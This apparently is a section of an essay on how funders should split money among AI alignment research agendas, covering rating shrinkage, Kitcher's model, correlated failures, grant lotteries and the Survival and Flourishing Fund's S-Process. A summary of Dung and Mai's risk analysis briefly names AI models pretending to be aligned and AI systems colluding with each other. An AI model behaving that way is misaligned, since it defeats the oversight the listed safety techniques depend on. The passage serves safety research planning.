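| Agenda | Rating | Value at face value | Value after shrinkage | Equal split | Face-value split | Shrunken split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
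| A | +1.5 | 28.6 | 1.96 | $2.00M | $8.66M | $3.54M |
| B | +0.5 | 3.1 | 1.25 | $2.00M | $0.93M | $2.27M |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | $2.00M | $0.30M | $1.81M |
| D | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | $2.00M | $0.10M | $1.45M |
| E | −1.5 | 0.03 | 0.51 | $2.00M | $0.01M | $0.93M |

Taken at face value, the expert's ratings imply that A is worth more than 800 times as much as E. After shrinkage, the ratio is a little under 4. Splitting $10 million according to the shrunken estimates produces as much expected progress as splitting $11 million equally or nearly $28 million according to the face-value ratings.

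These figures assume perfect validity. With a validity of 0.25, the best split would give A $2.35 million and E $1.68 million, and an equal split would need only 0.6% more money to match it. The expert's favorite would still get the most, but someone looking at the grants might not notice that the funder had used ratings.

### Guessing the tilt wrong

A funder has to guess s and validity, and can only roughly estimate reliability, but moderate errors do little harm. A funder who tilts the budget half as far as they should still gets three quarters of the possible gain. One who tilts it twice as far as they should does no better than an equal split, and one who tilts it further does worse.

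For example, if the true reliability is 0.08, a funder who assumes 0.5 tilts the budget 2.5 times as far as they should and would do better with equal shares. A funder who assumes 0.2 tilts it about 1.6 times as far as they should and still does slightly better than equal shares. The easiest way to overshoot is to shrink the ratings for reliability but not for validity, which makes the tilt 1/q times as large as it should be. If validity is below 0.5, as it probably is in alignment, a funder who makes this mistake also does worse than with equal shares.

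When only validity is in doubt, the funder should still favor higher-rated agendas, using the average of the tilts that each possible validity would justify. Suppose s is 1, reliability is 0.5, and validity is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The funder should then give an agenda rated one standard deviation above average about 1.5 times as much as one rated the same distance below. This costs about 1% of the budget whichever validity is right, while an equal split costs 0.3% if validity is 0.1 and 6% if it is 0.5.

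### Returns that diminish more slowly

Logarithmic returns favor spreading money across agendas, and taken literally they imply that giving any agenda nothing is infinitely bad. If progress instead grows with the square root of spending, the funder should give each agenda a share proportional to the square of its expected value. With s = 1, r = 0.2 and perfect validity, the best funding ratio between agendas one standard deviation above and below average rises from 2.4 to 6. An equal split then needs 22% more money to match the best split, up from 11%.

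More generally, if progress grows with spending to the power α, shares should be proportional to expected value raised to the power 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, where returns are close to proportional, the best funding ratio in the same example is about 7,700, so nearly the whole budget goes to a few agendas. Even a weak signal then has a large effect on the split, and so does an error in estimating that signal. The right split depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish for whole agendas, which is uncertain.

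The model also leaves out money from other sources. As with iterative alignment and the learning-theoretic agenda, the split should depend on each agenda's total funding, so a new funder may do best by giving everything to whichever of two equally promising agendas has less funding.

### Where the next researcher adds most

The philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out the same principle for people instead of money in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either using X-ray crystallography or building models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so everyone uses it, and the structure remains unknown because only model building could have found it.

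A sensible planner would assign each new chemist to the method where one more person raises the chance of success most. Kitcher first supposes that n people give a method a chance of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. If N people are available and only one of the methods can work, the best number for the first method is

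n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

The planner starts from an equal split and moves people toward the better method according to the logarithm of how much better it is. With 50 researchers, k = 0.1, and limits of 40% and 20%, the formula assigns about 28 people to the first method and 22 to the second. This split has a 55.4% combined chance of success, compared with 55.1% for an equal split and 39.7% for putting everyone on the better method. But if each method responds a tenth as quickly to added researchers, returns are nearly proportional to headcount over this range, and everyone should work on the better method.

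Kitcher's planner knows the true prospects of each method. A funder has only shrunken estimates, which makes the best split more equal still.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people, where progress is slow at first, speeds up as the team grows and then levels off. A method with a fraction x of the people it can use achieves 3x² − 2x³ of its potential. If there are too few people to fully staff even one method, Kitcher finds that everyone should work on the better one.

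For example, a funder might have enough money to pay 50 researchers for a year and 20 equally promising new agendas to choose from, each of which can use ten people. On this curve, an equal split would put 2.5 researchers on each agenda and achieve about 16% of its potential. The total equals the full potential of 3.1 agendas. Five teams of ten would achieve the full potential of 5 agendas, and seven teams of about seven would achieve the equivalent of 5.6. The funder should therefore leave out thirteen agendas, even without ratings to help choose which. An established agenda already has a team, so the minimum size matters mostly for new ones.

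The need for a critical mass can also keep everyone in a field stuck on one approach. A researcher who leaves for another approach can't make it productive alone, so nobody leaves. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director can solve this problem by moving a whole group at once. In alignment, a funder could do the same with a grant large enough to start a full team.

### Many agendas can share one weakness

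The model adds up progress across agendas as if each helped separately. A funder may care more about whether at least one approach works, in which case it matters whether agendas fail together. Suppose A and B each have a 20% chance of working but depend on the same assumption, so that either both work or neither does. C has a 10% chance, independent of the others. Funding A and B gives a 20% chance that something works, while funding A and C gives 28%. A panel that correctly rated each agenda on its own would still rank C last.

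Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which conditions could defeat several alignment techniques at once. They considered seven:

- developers being unwilling to accept the cost of safety
- sudden or extreme growth in AI abilities
- models that learn early to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems that collude with each other
- harmful behavior that spreads from narrow training, as in the emergent misalignment experiments
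- tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it
- alignment training that carries over badly to new situations

They then judged whether each condition would threaten each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People's judgments of a model's answers train it | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model judges the answers by written principles | 6 |
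| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | 2 |

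AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. If a funder gives these three techniques equal shares, all three shares therefore depend mostly on the same assumptions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only poor generalization clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

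They also argue that research should often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more dependable one that fails when the others do. In their example, ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

Two people made the classifications, and they call their analysis exploratory. In their table they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in their text they write that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two conditions to four. Counting conditions also gives likely and unlikely ones equal weight. A funder could ask several experts to fill in the same grid independently and use only the overlaps they agree on.

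### Bayesian ranking and close calls

When agendas need a minimum amount of funding, the funder has to decide which ones to leave out. The Swiss National Science Foundation has a method for similar decisions about grants, described in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021). The method treats each score as the sum of the proposal's quality, the assessor's usual severity and chance. It uses a Bayesian model to estimate all three, which automatically shrinks the quality estimates.

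Shrinkage can reorder a list when some items have more raters than others, as in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Suppose a single rater has a reliability of 0.2 and the mean score is 3.5. An area with an average of 5.0 from three raters shrinks to 4.1, while one with 4.4 from sixteen raters shrinks only to 4.2 and moves ahead.

Heyard and colleagues then calculate each proposal's expected rank, which is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better. They draw a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal the budget covers. Proposals clearly above the line get funded. A proposal whose 50% interval (the range that has an even chance of containing its true rank) crosses the line goes into a lottery for the remaining money.

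They applied the method to five panels that had scored fellowship applications in February 2020. In three panels the line fell in a gap, so no lottery was needed. In medicine, the method would fund five of the 14 proposals the panel discussed, reject five and draw two winners from the other four. In simulations with ten assessors and 50 proposals, the simplest version of the model reduced the average squared error in rank by 14% compared with ranking by plain averages.

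The foundation chose 50% intervals to keep the lotteries small, a choice Heyard and colleagues describe as political. Even so, a lottery among alignment agendas could be large. Suppose a funder can pay for seven of 20 agendas, and the panel's average has a reliability of 0.5. In the bell-curve model, with perfect validity, roughly three agendas would be clearly above the funding line and eight clearly below. The other nine would enter a draw for four places. With realistic validity, nearly all 20 would enter the draw.

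### What a lottery can and can't do

Lotteries for research money are no longer unusual. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, two of the researchers who suggested a draw among NIH's top 20%, argued in 2016 that the existing system is "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reports that New Zealand's Health Research Council began using partial lotteries in 2013, and that the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation now choose at random among proposals above a threshold.

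A lottery doesn't raise expected value if the funder trusts its own probabilities. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder with a complete probability model can always do at least as well by choosing outright. An agenda slightly above the funding line has a slightly higher expected value than one slightly below it, and a lottery loses that small advantage.

The case for randomizing applies to a funder who can't assign probabilities and wants to guard against the worst case. Suppose two proposals have overlapping ranges of possible quality and there is money for one. In the worst case, a fixed choice is certain to pick the worse proposal, while a coin toss still has an even chance of picking the better one. The MERIT algorithm extends this idea to long lists of proposals. It never funds one proposal while rejecting another whose entire range is higher, which can happen when a funder draws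 at random from everything over a threshold.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that offering more grants under the Swiss method can lower some proposals' chances of funding. On the foundation's 2020 data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. MERIT can have the same problem, but it avoids another flaw of the Swiss method, in which a tiny change to one proposal's estimate can switch the method from choosing winners outright to drawing from the whole list. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) continues this work on stability.

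For alignment, the best reason to use a lottery may be that a funder can learn from it. If a draw decides which of nine similar agendas get money, the losers are a fair comparison group, and later differences reflect the funding rather than the panel's choice. Nine agendas are too few to show much, but a funder that runs lotteries for many small proposals could learn how much its money helps. To learn whether ratings predict success, it would also have to fund some proposals with low ratings.

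A funder that can divide its money finely doesn't need a lottery to treat close calls fairly, because a tilted split gives similar amounts to agendas with similar ratings. No agenda loses all its funding because of a small rating error.

### Combining evaluators who disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and others, uses a process built around disagreement among its evaluators, called recommenders. Each recommender specifies how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, instead of giving each application a single score (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). An algorithm then gives the recommenders turns at allocating money, and each turn's money goes to the applicant that ranks highest in that recommender's figures at that point. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their figures. The funder separately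 specifies how much it values deferring to each recommender, and can adjust the final grants.

This is close to Kitcher's rule, since money goes where the next dollar seems to do the most good. Recommenders also state the value of money directly, which avoids the problem that a step from 3 to 4 on a rating scale has no fixed meaning. A funder who finds one camp's assumptions more plausible can give its members more influence without averaging their views with everyone else's.

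The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve people. Six were on a main track, and two smaller tracks concentrated on freedom and fairness. The S-Process generally favors applications that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. In 2025 the fund added a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's figures.

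| Applicant | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS, a research program | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA, a biosecurity project | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI, a safety research group | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

These amounts can't be read as ratings, because the tracks had different aims and a dollar is worth less to one track once another has funded the applicant. A small sum therefore doesn't prove a low opinion. Still, the first three applicants got nearly all their money from one track, while FAR AI got most of its from the simulated average, as we'd expect for an applicant that many recommenders liked but few put first.

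Wang's study of rejected conference papers supports giving the average more weight. Papers chosen by their average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than papers chosen for one reviewer's unusually strong support. But Wang also cites a study of the US energy research agency ARPA-E, where program directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, with no clear harm to short-term results. None of this evidence measures the rare, enormous successes that the fund's process might be better at finding.

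The fund's public descriptions don't mention shrinkage. If a recommender's figures make one applicant look 30 times as valuable as another, the algorithm uses them as they are. The face-value split did so badly because it made the same mistake. Having recommenders take turns limits the damage, because one person's overconfidence affects only part of the budget. A funder could limit the damage further by shrinking each person's figures before running the algorithm.

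The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, says its recommenders change from round to round. An applicant that one group overlooked can therefore be considered by another. The fund could also learn how reliable its recommenders are by having two groups evaluate some of the same applications without talking to each other. It already collects everything else it would need to estimate how closely its grants should follow their judgments.
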